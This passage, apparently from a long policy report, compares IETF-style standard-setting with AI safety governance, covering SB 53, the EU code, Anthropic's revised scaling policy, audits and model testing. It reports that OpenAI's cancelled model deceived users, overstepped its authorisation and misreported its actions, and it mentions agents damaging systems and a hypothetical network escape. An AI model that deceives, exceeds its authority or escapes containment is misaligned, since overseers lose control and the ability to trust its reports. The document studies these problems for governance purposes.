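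California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. Its author was Scott Wiener, a state senator whose stricter bill the governor had vetoed a year earlier. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, explain significant changes to it and report serious incidents to the state. Anthropic supported the bill.

| Text | Who approved it | What a company risks by breaking it |
|---|---|---|
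| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Anthropic's board | Criticism |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies and the host governments | Criticism |
| EU code, 2025 | Independent chairs, then the Commission and member states | A fine of up to 3% of turnover, if it has also breached the AI Act |
| SB 53, 2025 | California's legislature and governor | Up to $1 million per violation |

A million-dollar fine is a millionth of the value of a trillion-dollar company, so SB 53 probably relies more on publicity than on fines. The law also lets companies decide most of what they promise. Because a developer breaks the law if it falls short of its own framework, it has a reason to promise less. Anthropic now meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so its Responsible Scaling Policy, which started this practice, is still voluntary.

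Later bills try to fix this weakness. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits of whether a company follows its own framework, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. GAAIA, a 269-page federal bill, would also have auditors judge whether the company's measures are adequate. If it passes, a company could no longer satisfy an auditor just by following a weak framework.

### How the EU drafted its code

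The Commission's AI Office began the drafting in September 2024 with about a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere. They did not vote. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led four working groups, published three drafts and decided what to change in response to comments. Outsiders could see who was responsible for the text, which they still cannot do for the EU's harmonised standards.

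The developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, because the developers would have to follow the code. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that this gave the developers privileged access, while most other participants could only submit written comments and join large online meetings. Reporters Without Borders left the process over the third draft, which it thought neglected the threat to reliable information. That draft also moved large-scale discrimination from the risks that every signatory must assess to a list of risks to consider.

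Meta also objected to the final code and refused to sign it, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code.

The change on discrimination, which went in the companies' favour, is better evidence of whether the code was balanced than complaints from both sides. But the code kept the duties on catastrophic risk, which some of the companies' own researchers had wanted. The workshops were for providers, and those researchers had no seats of their own. If a company's safety team and its lawyers disagreed about a draft, the chairs would probably have heard only the position the company settled on.

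### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped the commitment to pause. The commitment had never been absolute. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, the policy required only that a competitor be about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

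The old policy started from strict safeguards, which Anthropic could relax if others did not match them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) starts from weaker requirements. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it lacks a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and either it has a clear lead or all its competitors with such models can make that argument. If Anthropic had no clear lead and could not make the argument, but four of its five rivals could, it would have no duty to delay until it caught up. It would only have to make "a significant effort" to match any better safeguard it could adopt at similar cost. Anthropic also decides for itself which of these situations it is in.

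Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was that if one company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could mean a pause.

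Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it, because Anthropic had kept its existing safeguards and they thought an honest policy was better than a promise the company would not keep. They also welcomed the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and which cover some unreleased models. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund thought a pause would have alarmed the public far more than Anthropic admitting high risk in a report alongside a new release. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

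The competition argument is serious, but it is also a reason not to let companies set their own limits. If a company can keep a burdensome limit only when its rivals do the same, someone has to impose that limit on all of them. Anthropic takes a similar view in its policy, which recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive proposed legislation that would include audits and limits on the speed of development.

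Companies also choose which dangers their policies cover. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, criticises Anthropic for concentrating on future catastrophes and giving too little attention to harm from current systems. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also dropped, without explanation, references to cyber operations, which the company had previously listed as a capability under assessment. The British institute's accident with an Anthropic model five months later was far from a catastrophe, but it makes the missing explanation harder to excuse.

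Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually abandoned their own bans on military uses of their models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning about the dangers, and of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. Its signatories include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and the founder of a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers listed the dropped pause among their main charges.

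The statement accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened" its pledges. That is an unfair description of the February revision, which Anthropic announced with an essay explaining its reasons. The organisers have a better case about the years before, when many people thought the pause was binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

The organisers also accuse Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. The investor David Sacks makes almost the opposite charge, that Anthropic stokes fear of AI to get strict rules that only it can easily meet (Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026)). Both charges could be true of a company that supports rules matching what it already does and resists the rest. SB 53 partly fits that pattern, since Anthropic had a framework before the law required one. But most of its main rivals had one too, so the law gave it little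 advantage.

None of the roughly 90 signatories shown on the statement's website lists a current job at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. Some have commercial interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. So the statement is good evidence that many prominent outsiders distrust Anthropic, but it provides little evidence of what the company's own researchers think.

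### Decisions that cost something

Companies have also held back when it cost them money. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the July break-in at Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its model training (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked of it (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

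Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorisation and one on reporting its actions. Practitioners could turn that comparison into a standard requiring each new model to do no worse than the last on a fixed set of safety tests. The rule would be easy to check, but it would depend on a good starting point. If the old model misreported its actions in 3% of tasks, a new model at 3% would pass without anyone having decided whether 3% was acceptable.

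OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after The Wall Street Journal reported it. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so OpenAI lost perhaps a month or two of sales.

At the end of November Anthropic revealed that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei wrote that the company wanted better security and alignment first and that no incident had prompted the delay. The announcement came twelve days after the statement against Anthropic, but the company had planned to start in November, so it may have decided on the delay before the statement appeared.

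Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay probably set Anthropic back a good deal, but the public may have gained much less from it. The forecaster Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the step but thought that very low risk would require many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. So even a company that sincerely accepts a limit that sets it back may not make AI much safer by doing so.

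### What the Frontier Model Forum can settle

The companies can act together through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes short briefs and technical reports on subjects such as capability thresholds, testing and safety frameworks, and its members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. The members fund the Forum, and their representatives sit on its board. Outsiders may contribute to its work, but they have no vote or right of appeal. They normally see a finished text without the objections that an IETF mailing list would preserve.

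Pistillo, who works at the evaluator Apollo Research, proposed using the Forum as a first stage. The companies' thresholds are too vague for outsiders to verify. OpenAI's original framework, for instance, referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, and people could disagree about when a model provides it. Pistillo would replace such phrases with a list of precursory capabilities, the smaller skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. To break into a bank's network unaided, for example, a model must be able to find a software flaw and write code to exploit it. Evaluators could test for each skill separately and warn while the model still lacked the last one.

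Under this plan, the Forum's members would reach a preliminary consensus, and a body such as ISO, NIST or CEN-CENELEC would then turn it into a formal standard with wider participation. This makes good use of what insiders know. But the companies would decide which capabilities went on the first list, and a committee working from that list might never discuss the ones they left out. The Forum could reduce that risk by publishing the capabilities it rejected, with reasons.

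### Researchers and their employers

Individual researchers cannot join the Forum because its members are companies, whereas people take part in the IETF as individuals. When Craig Partridge attacked the choice of CLNP in 1992, he publicly contradicted Lyman Chapin, who worked at the same company. He could give all his reasons because the protocols were public.

Researchers at AI companies usually can't publish the test results that would make their arguments convincing, because confidentiality agreements cover them. Many also own shares in their employer. Anthropic is now a $1 trillion public company, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). A researcher with $3 million in shares would lose $150,000 if a safety delay lowered the share price by 5%. A standards committee should know about such holdings, though they don't make the researcher dishonest.

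Researchers have some power over their employers because they are scarce and can work elsewhere. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why, and claims those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This can only work for practices that candidates can see from outside, and Amodei has an obvious interest in people believing his claim.

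They also speak collectively. On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. Of the 1,134 people who signed on the first day, 533 worked for Anthropic and 330 for OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day.

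Researchers and employers made this statement together, since Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed it. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously. The public list gives an employer for most of the anonymous signers, and some may have had bosses who disagreed with the statement. Still, if so many people preferred not to put their names to a request that several of their leaders had endorsed, openly disagreeing with those leaders must be much harder.

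### Protection for people who dissent

News reports in 2024 revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then gave up the practice. That June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, several of them anonymous, published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of AI's dangers were not yet illegal. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum alleges that Anthropic also used concealed clauses of this kind and dropped them only after OpenAI was criticised.

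Anthropic's current policy is considerably better. It bars agreements that would discourage current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, to a choice of recipients, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. Most staff can also read the full Risk Reports, so they can tell whether a redaction hides something important. But the chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board or the trust that advises the board decides whether a staff objection counts. The board can also change the policy, and Anthropic issued three more versions in the three months after version 3.0.

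SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Companies can't withdraw this protection, and employees don't need to show that anyone broke the law, which addresses part of the 2024 letter. The protection covers only these employees and doesn't extend to telling the press or the public. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel.

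Some researchers resign before they speak. One left Anthropic in 2026 and accused it of "gambling with our lives", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Outsiders could not tell who was right, because the company held the evidence. A researcher who stays is protected when taking test results to the attorney general, but has no similar protection for showing them to the committee writing the standard.

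## How far does the IETF's example carry over to AI safety?

People who want AI's builders to write its rules often cite the Internet as the model. An article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* calls for an "IETF for AI" with neutral governance. *Learning From Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability*, published by Tech Policy Press, draws a similar lesson from the Internet's victory over OSI and its formal, top-down committees.

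Michael Froomkin, who defended the IETF's procedure in 2003, was cautious about comparing other bodies to it. In CircleID's *Interview With Michael Froomkin*, Froomkin said that bodies facing doubts about their legitimacy like to suggest that they resemble the IETF, and that some, such as ICANN, haven't earned the comparison. ICANN, which coordinates Internet domain names, also talked about consensus and governed the same network. But if two firms want to run the same domain, one of them has to lose, whereas almost everyone at the IETF gained from having a common standard, even one they had argued against. Froomkin also blamed ICANN's leaders for shutting out people who disagreed with them, so the harder questions were only part of the trouble. Still, ICANN's record suggests that the IETF's authority depended on its circumstances as well as its procedure.

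### Five conditions

The argument for deferring to the IETF's engineers has five premises:

1. The people who decided had to live with the result.
2. Nobody had to adopt a standard.
3. Engineers could test a claim by running code.
4. The participants mostly wanted the same thing.
5. Anyone could read the documents.

The IETF's engineers had good reason to look for the right answer because they wanted the same thing and had to live with the result. Running code and open documents exposed their mistakes, and voluntary adoption limited the damage from any that got through. Froomkin wrote that "no one dies" if the engineers fail to agree at all.

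Outsiders therefore have good reason to accept practitioners' agreement on a question when these conditions hold for it. The conditions need not all hold equally. Patients defer to surgeons who will never have the operation themselves, partly because hospitals record the results and patients can refuse. But if people can't refuse, a mistake will reach all of them, so the other conditions have to hold more strongly. The IETF never met the conditions perfectly, since companies paid most of its participants and its choice of IPv6 affected people who had never heard of it.

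### Harm to people outside the room

Network operators who helped standardise a bad routing protocol could expect trouble on their own networks. If an AI model helps someone make a weapon, most of the victims will have had no part in deciding how to test it. Researchers at AI companies could also die in a catastrophe, but they share in profits that most people at risk don't receive, which gives them a reason to accept more risk than the public would.

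The IETF has a milder version of this problem. Nottingham's *The Internet is for End Users*, which the IAB approved, argues that the IETF should favour users when their interests conflict with those of other parties. Users include people who never touch the system, such as someone in a photograph that it processes. The statement concedes that the IETF has no unique insight into what is good for users. It advises engineers to go to affected groups' own events instead of expecting them to join a mailing list, and warns that neither civil society groups nor government staff automatically represent users.

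The best reply is to give the people at risk their own representatives. In the United States, the boards that approve research on human subjects must include at least one member who is not a scientist and at least one with no other tie to the institution. These members can ask why a risk is worth taking, a question specialists may have stopped asking. Lay representatives are much less able to spot a test that makes a model look safer than it is. Mueller and Yoo (2025) warn in *Taking Standards Seriously* that participants with less technical knowledge may struggle to see when a design choice favours industry. So representatives close the gap only for questions a lay person can follow.

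### Standards that firms cannot refuse

Alvestrand (2004), in *A Mission Statement for the IETF*, wrote that the IETF does not try to mandate or police the use of its standards. A standard only specifies how to do something if people say they are following it. In practice, anyone who refused might have nobody to communicate with, and Froomkin called leaving "trivially easy" but lonely.

AI safety standards are becoming less voluntary as the EU's AI Act and other laws come to rely on them. But making them purely voluntary again would not recreate the conditions the IETF worked under, because an engineer who ignored an Internet standard mostly hurt their own network, while a developer who ignores a safety standard saves money and leaves other people with the risk. Mueller and Yoo, who argue for private AI standards, accept that firms gain from adopting standards that make products work together,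 while a standard against discrimination may bring them costs and no quick benefit.

The Internet's own history with security supports this. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) describes how the Internet's designers built the early network for a small community that trusted each other. In 1988 a graduate student's self-copying program disabled over 6,000 computers. Adding security afterwards was slow, partly because each network gained little from a secure protocol until the others had it too. Free tools, browser warnings about unencrypted sites, and a rule that US federal websites must use encryption spurred the adoption of encrypted web pages. So even on the Internet, engineers needed more than a good specification and goodwill to make people safer.

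An elected legislature has the right to compel firms to comply, and it can let them show compliance by means other than the standard, as the EU does. But that right doesn't show that the practitioners' text is fit for purpose. An agreement that once bound only people who chose to use it now binds others, so outsiders have less reason to accept it merely because the drafters agreed.

### Testing for a disaster that has not happened

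Engineers can check directly whether two routers exchange packets. Under the IETF's 1996 rules, a specification needed two unrelated implementations before it could move past its first stage. Even this test had weaknesses. In a 2013 exchange on an IETF mailing list, one participant took the motto "rough consensus and running code" to mean the rough consensus of "those with running code". Another warned that people could game this rule by writing barely usable code and then claiming to be right because the other side had none.

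Safety measures against rare disasters are much harder to test than internet protocols. Suppose a safeguard is meant to cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.1%. The chance of ten years without a disaster is 99% (0.999¹⁰) if the safeguard works and 90% (0.99¹⁰) if it does nothing. Someone who was 50% confident that it works should be only about 52% confident after ten such years. Trying things out can also cause harm, which is why a contributor to CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance* asked whether a technical-first model is even possible for AI.

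The closest counterpart to running code is having a second team repeat a test, which guards against one team's mistakes. Teams can also test a safeguard by trying to get past it. Even if 500 independent attempts all fail, the success rate could still be 0.6%, because at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of seeing 500 failures (0.994⁵⁰⁰). If users then made a million similar attempts, up to 6,000 might succeed.

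Testers can therefore estimate a useful upper limit on how often a safeguard fails, but only against attackers like themselves. They can also all get the same result from a test that measures the wrong thing, such as a biology quiz when the concern is laboratory skill. Replication closes most of the gap for a narrow claim about what a model did under stated conditions, but does little to close it for the claim that a disaster will not happen.

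### Rivals and secrets

At the IETF, participants' employers often had money at stake, but a common standard usually enlarged the market for all of them. AI developers compete on speed, and that competition was Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause. A commenter on the forum post *How Technical Safety Standards Could Promote TAI Safety* ("TAI" means transformative AI) feared that standards, like a promise to pause, would hold back the most responsible developers.

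Mueller and Yoo reply that firms have other reasons to behave responsibly. Governments may regulate if private standards look weak. Complying with a widely accepted standard may help a firm defend itself in court, as evidence of reasonable care. Companies that left an inclusive standards body for a laxer one would risk a public backlash. Cihon, in an early report on AI standards, also pointed out that firms around the world have accepted significant costs under environmental standards. So firms will probably accept some safety standards that cost them money. But a firm that wants to avoid a law only has to do enough to prevent it, which may be much less than the public needs.

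Froomkin suggested another approach in the second part of the CircleID interview. People whose interests clash can look for agreement on a fair procedure and then let it decide, even by voting. This is sensible, but a vote among rivals mainly shows which side had more votes. It therefore gives up the part of the original argument that said engineers' agreement about a protocol gave outsiders some evidence that the protocol was good.

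Confidentiality makes it harder to check whose reasons are good. The IETF publishes its drafts, mailing lists, attendance lists and minutes, while AI companies keep much of their safety evidence confidential. Letting a few trusted outsiders read it, as METR did at OpenAI and Anthropic, can be a good substitute for publishing it if they have a legal right to see what they ask for, as aircraft and nuclear inspectors generally do. METR has no such right, so its access only partly makes up for the lack of publication.

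### The closest match in AI

AI agent protocols fit the five conditions much better than safety rules do. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. It gives agents a common format for using outside tools. Anyone can read it, and using it is voluntary. Developers can see whether a connection works, and they benefit as more people adopt it.

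The governance of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) looks little like the IETF's. Anthropic gave MCP to a new Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Bucknall and colleagues found that eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, each appoint one member of the foundation's governing board. The charter caps this top tier at eight, and a lower tier of paying members shares a single seat. Two lead maintainers have ultimate authority over the protocol and hold their posts for life. Ordinary contributors have no way to remove unpopular leaders, whereas at the IETF a group of randomly selected volunteers chooses the leaders and another such group can dismiss them.

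Bucknall and colleagues accept that their comparison is imperfect, because publicly funded researchers developed the Internet's protocols over decades, while companies built the agent protocols in months. CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance* goes further and attributes the Internet's institutions to a unique time, place and group of people. That is a reason not to expect another IETF to appear by itself, but it doesn't explain why a foundation couldn't give contributors a few seats, as comparable Linux Foundation projects do.

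A dispute in April 2026 showed a limit to deferring to a protocol's developers. The security firm OX Security reported that MCP's official software passes commands from a settings file to the computer's operating system without checking them, so an attacker who altered the file could run any program. Anthropic answered that MCP is designed on the assumption that the file can be trusted, and that developers of the host applications must add their own safeguards. One proposed fix would have stopped every existing server launched this way from starting until its author had published a new file describing it. MCP's developers know best what such a fix would break, but that knowledge doesn't settle whether they or the people using their software should carry the risk, and they had an interest of their own in that question.

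### Two questions about one model

A new model that is very good at finding security flaws could help defenders repair software and help criminals break into hospitals. One question is how to measure its ability to break into systems. Another is how much added risk of attack the public should accept in return for better defences.

| Condition | How to measure the ability | How much risk to accept |
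|---|---|---|
| Deciders live with the result | Partly, since evaluators rely on their own methods | Hardly, since most victims are outsiders |
| People can refuse | Yes, since rival methods can exist side by side | No, since one release exposes everyone |
| Tests can settle disputes | Largely, by repeating the test | No |
| Participants want the same thing | Mostly, among evaluators | No |
| Anyone can read the documents | The method, but not all the data | The reasons, but not all the evidence |

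Evaluators have a strong claim over the measurement, because they know what makes a test misleading and a second team can catch their errors.

Now suppose they all agree on the results. Releasing the model would raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, which adds two expected deaths a year. It would also lead to better defences, which would save five people a year. On expected deaths alone, the release would save more people than it killed. But nobody asked the people who might die, and many societies fear one large disaster more than the same number of deaths spread out. For years, Dutch guidance on hazardous plants treated an accident that killed 100 people as acceptable only if it was 100 times less likely than one that killed 10, although ten times less likely would have kept the expected deaths equal. Engineers can apply either rule,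 but they can't determine by experiment which one to use.

In 1999 the IETF had to decide whether its standards should include features for wiretapping. Nearly 500 people joined a mailing list on the question and 29 spoke at a meeting, but they did not agree on whether wiretapping was right. The IETF (2000) then declined to take a moral position. It called itself "the wrong forum" for needs arising from individual countries' laws, and said bodies with authority in a single jurisdiction were more suitable. It did warn, on engineering grounds, that such features would make protocols more complex and less secure. Leaving the features out had political effects, since it suited opponents of wiretapping, but the IETF claimed authority only over what its members knew about.

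Method and acceptable risk are not always easy to separate. Mueller and Yoo note that they overlap in benchmarks for bias, and they also overlap in a hacking test with a pass mark. Evaluators who call a model dangerous after 1 success in 100 attempts will raise some false alarms, while those who wait for 50 successes will miss some dangerous models. Setting the pass mark therefore means choosing how much risk to accept. Practitioners have a stronger claim to design the test and measure its error rates, but not to set the pass mark.

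### Aviation, nuclear power and medicine

Older safety fields have faced the same division. Microsoft's *Global Governance*, a collection of expert studies of international institutions and governance theory, concludes that identifying the functions AI governance needs matters more than finding the best analogy for AI. This is good advice because each field fits a different part of the problem.

In aviation, regulators set the limit and engineers work out how to meet it. American and European regulators require any failure that could destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which their guidance puts at about one in a billion flight hours. Industry committees write the methods for showing that a design meets this limit. Nobody can run a test for a billion hours, so engineers combine the failure rates of individual systems. If two independent systems each have a 1 in 100,000 chance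 of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion.

This arithmetic is harder to use for AI because two safeguards may share a weakness. Two safeguards that each miss 1% of attacks will both miss only 1 in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but the second adds nothing if they use similar models and miss the same attacks. Aviation also shows the danger when the check on the method fails. Boeing employees did part of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf. The company's analysis assumed that pilots would quickly correct a fault in a control system that relied on one sensor at a time. Two crashes involving that system killed 346 people.

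Nuclear power is closer to AI in one respect, because serious accidents are too rare to confirm anyone's estimates. In 1986, after public consultation, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members the president appoints, set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt death that people living near a plant face from all other accidents. Engineering societies write standards for estimating such risks, and the estimates rest on well-understood physics and long records of how pumps and valves fail. AI developers have nothing comparable for estimating how often a model will deceive its users.

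Medicine is the best guide to measuring whether a model helps people do something dangerous, because studies of this effect, known as uplift, work much like drug trials. After a drug trial, the regulator's own staff check the results, and the regulator weighs the drug's benefits against its harms. But the volunteers agreed to take part, and the harm from a drug falls mostly on the patients who take it. If a model could help someone attack a hospital, the people at greatest risk may never have used it.

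## How could standards bodies, institutes and researchers share authority?

Evaluators have the stronger claim to design a test, and elected bodies to decide how much risk to accept. Someone also has to run the test, check the tester, hear complaints and act when the result is bad. The published proposals give those jobs to different people.

### Powers for the state

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in November 2026 that decisions about risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with researchers informing them. Four of the ten gaps it listed matter before a company releases its model: Britain has not defined which risks are acceptable, has no right to see models, has too few controls on how companies use them before release, and has no power to halt a deployment. The committee made recommendations on all ten gaps and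 thought Britain might also need a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention.

The committee's best argument is that a company can go ahead with a model even if the AI Security Institute reaches a different conclusion about it, and that only a law can change this.

However, most leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law, as the committee acknowledged. Britain could keep a product off its own market, but it couldn't inspect how a Californian company uses a model in its own offices. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty to deal with this, covering any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Under the treaty, an international network of institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Such a treaty seems unlikely soon,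 because the existing network cannot make its members use the same test and China does not belong to it.

### Private verifiers under licence

Other proposals rely on the state's authority but have private organisations do the regulating. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) introduced a model in which a government sets the outcomes it wants, licenses private regulators and requires AI companies to hire one. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) adds that the government could authorise these regulators to collect fines. A company can pick the regulator that is cheapest or least disruptive, but in theory it cannot gain by picking a lax one, because a regulator that misses the government's targets loses its licence.

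This only works if the government can tell whether a regulator has met its targets. If disasters are rare, a careless regulator and a careful one could both have clean records for a decade, and companies would then have an incentive to choose the careless one. *Both eyes open* (2023) models the incentives and warns against paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour, since companies would learn how closely each regulator checks. It recommends paying them by default and withholding the money if they turn out to have missed unsafe behaviour. It also discusses whether new firms of this kind could survive or would be bought by AI companies.

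California has passed a much weaker version, SB 813. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the original bill gave developers immunity from civil claims over any model that an approved private body had certified. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that by October 2025 the bill's backers were rethinking that protection. A later version, which the California Assembly analysed, would have had a state commission write a minimum standard and an advanced one.

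The law the governor signed on 9 September 2026 omits both the immunity and the commission. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 2028 to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations". These organizations may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but their payment may not depend on the result. If they redact their annual reports, they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. No company has to hire one. In a lawsuit, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

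Dropping the immunity was a good decision, because a private certificate could otherwise have left victims with no legal claim. But companies now have less reason to volunteer for an audit, and those that expect a bad result can decline. Large customers or insurers could change that by asking for one.

Fathom, a nonprofit that backed SB 813, says in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter should be three separate entities. California's law does not fully separate these roles, because each verifier proposes its own metrics and methods when it applies. Companies could therefore choose the verifier with the easiest test unless the agency requires comparable tests. The agency must convene working groups to identify standards, and the groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors are likely to notice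 a rule that favours one of them, but they are unlikely to notice a rule that favours them all.

Two federal proposals would go further. GAAIA would require audits of the leading developers' safety measures twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). It would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years, which might prevent states from trying different schemes while nobody knows which works best. One safety group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The other proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require outside safety reviews and has OpenAI's support (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

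### Standards under a law, or before one

In the European Union, legislators write the law and private committees work out the detail. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) accepts this split but wants someone to check every request for a standard against fundamental rights before drafting starts. In 2023, such a check might have revealed that the Commission was leaving a technical committee to decide how much bias is acceptable. The check would require few resources, but it would not speed up the committees' work.

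Speed is the best argument for settling practice first and writing formal standards later, as the British institute plans to do. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that the length of the hacking tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Europe took 38 months to get from the Commission's request to its first published AI standard. At that pace, tasks would become nearly 200 times longer in 38 months, so a test from the start would be useless by the end. A formal standard could instead fix the parts that change slowly, such as how to record attempts and report errors, and refer to a list of test tasks that an institute keeps up to date. The drawback of practice without a standard is that no one has to follow it, and companies that take part can stop before finishing.

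In 2025 NIST began a pilot that opens the earliest stage of drafting to more people. Its staff collect ideas from anyone, write a "zero draft" and hand it to a standards body, which develops it under its usual procedure. A small charity that cannot afford two years of committee meetings can send in one set of comments. But it may lose its influence when the committee takes over, and NIST decides which comments shape the text the committee starts from. The standards body could help by publishing its reasons for each major change to the zero draft.

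An open body modeled on the IETF would be much better suited to setting protocols for AI agents than safety limits, partly because companies won't post the details of weapons tests to a public mailing list. A safety body could still copy some of the IETF's procedures.

### What the IETF's procedures could fix

After Kobe, the IETF kept the IAB as an adviser and gave the IESG the power to approve standards. AI governance needs a similar separation wherever one office does both jobs. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the NSA both set the classified standard for a model's hacking ability and decide which models meet it, so outsiders can't catch a mistake. But separating the jobs achieves little if the approver knows too little to disagree with the adviser.

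Choosing an appeals panel by lot, as the IETF chooses its nominating committee, would make it harder for a minister, a donor or a group of companies to pick its members. But a lottery does not increase the number of qualified people. If 50 people are qualified for a panel of five and 20 of them used to work for frontier developers, former employees would have a majority on 31% of the panels drawn. A cap on members per employer would stop one company from filling a committee, but it would not prevent these majorities, because the former employees could come from different companies. Since several independent evaluators share donors, a standards body could also count a main funder as an employer when it applies the cap.

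Fixed terms would help an institute's director give ministers bad news, provided the law also restricts early dismissal. The American centre lost a director within days of hiring him. Fixed terms would not protect an institute's budget. Recalling a chair is useful when the chair keeps ignoring objections, but it is much too slow for a dispute over a single model.

Appeals matter most where a few people judge whether a group has agreed. They give objectors a written answer that outsiders can read. But the IETF's appeals over ML-KEM lasted more than 14 months, and a company could finish the disputed work in that time.

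### A rule for halting a model inside a company

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament about a letter from the AI Security Institute, quoting its warning that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development (Byrne, 2026, in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Models can therefore do damage before anyone outside the company can buy them, as the agents at OpenAI did in July. A useful standard would specify when a test result requires a company to stop using a model internally.

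Suppose the rule covers one danger, an agent that breaks out of the company's network and damages other people's systems. If the model succeeds too often in a test, the company must stop running it as an agent on any connected computer. Staff may still study it on isolated machines so they can fix it.

| Decision | Who makes it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
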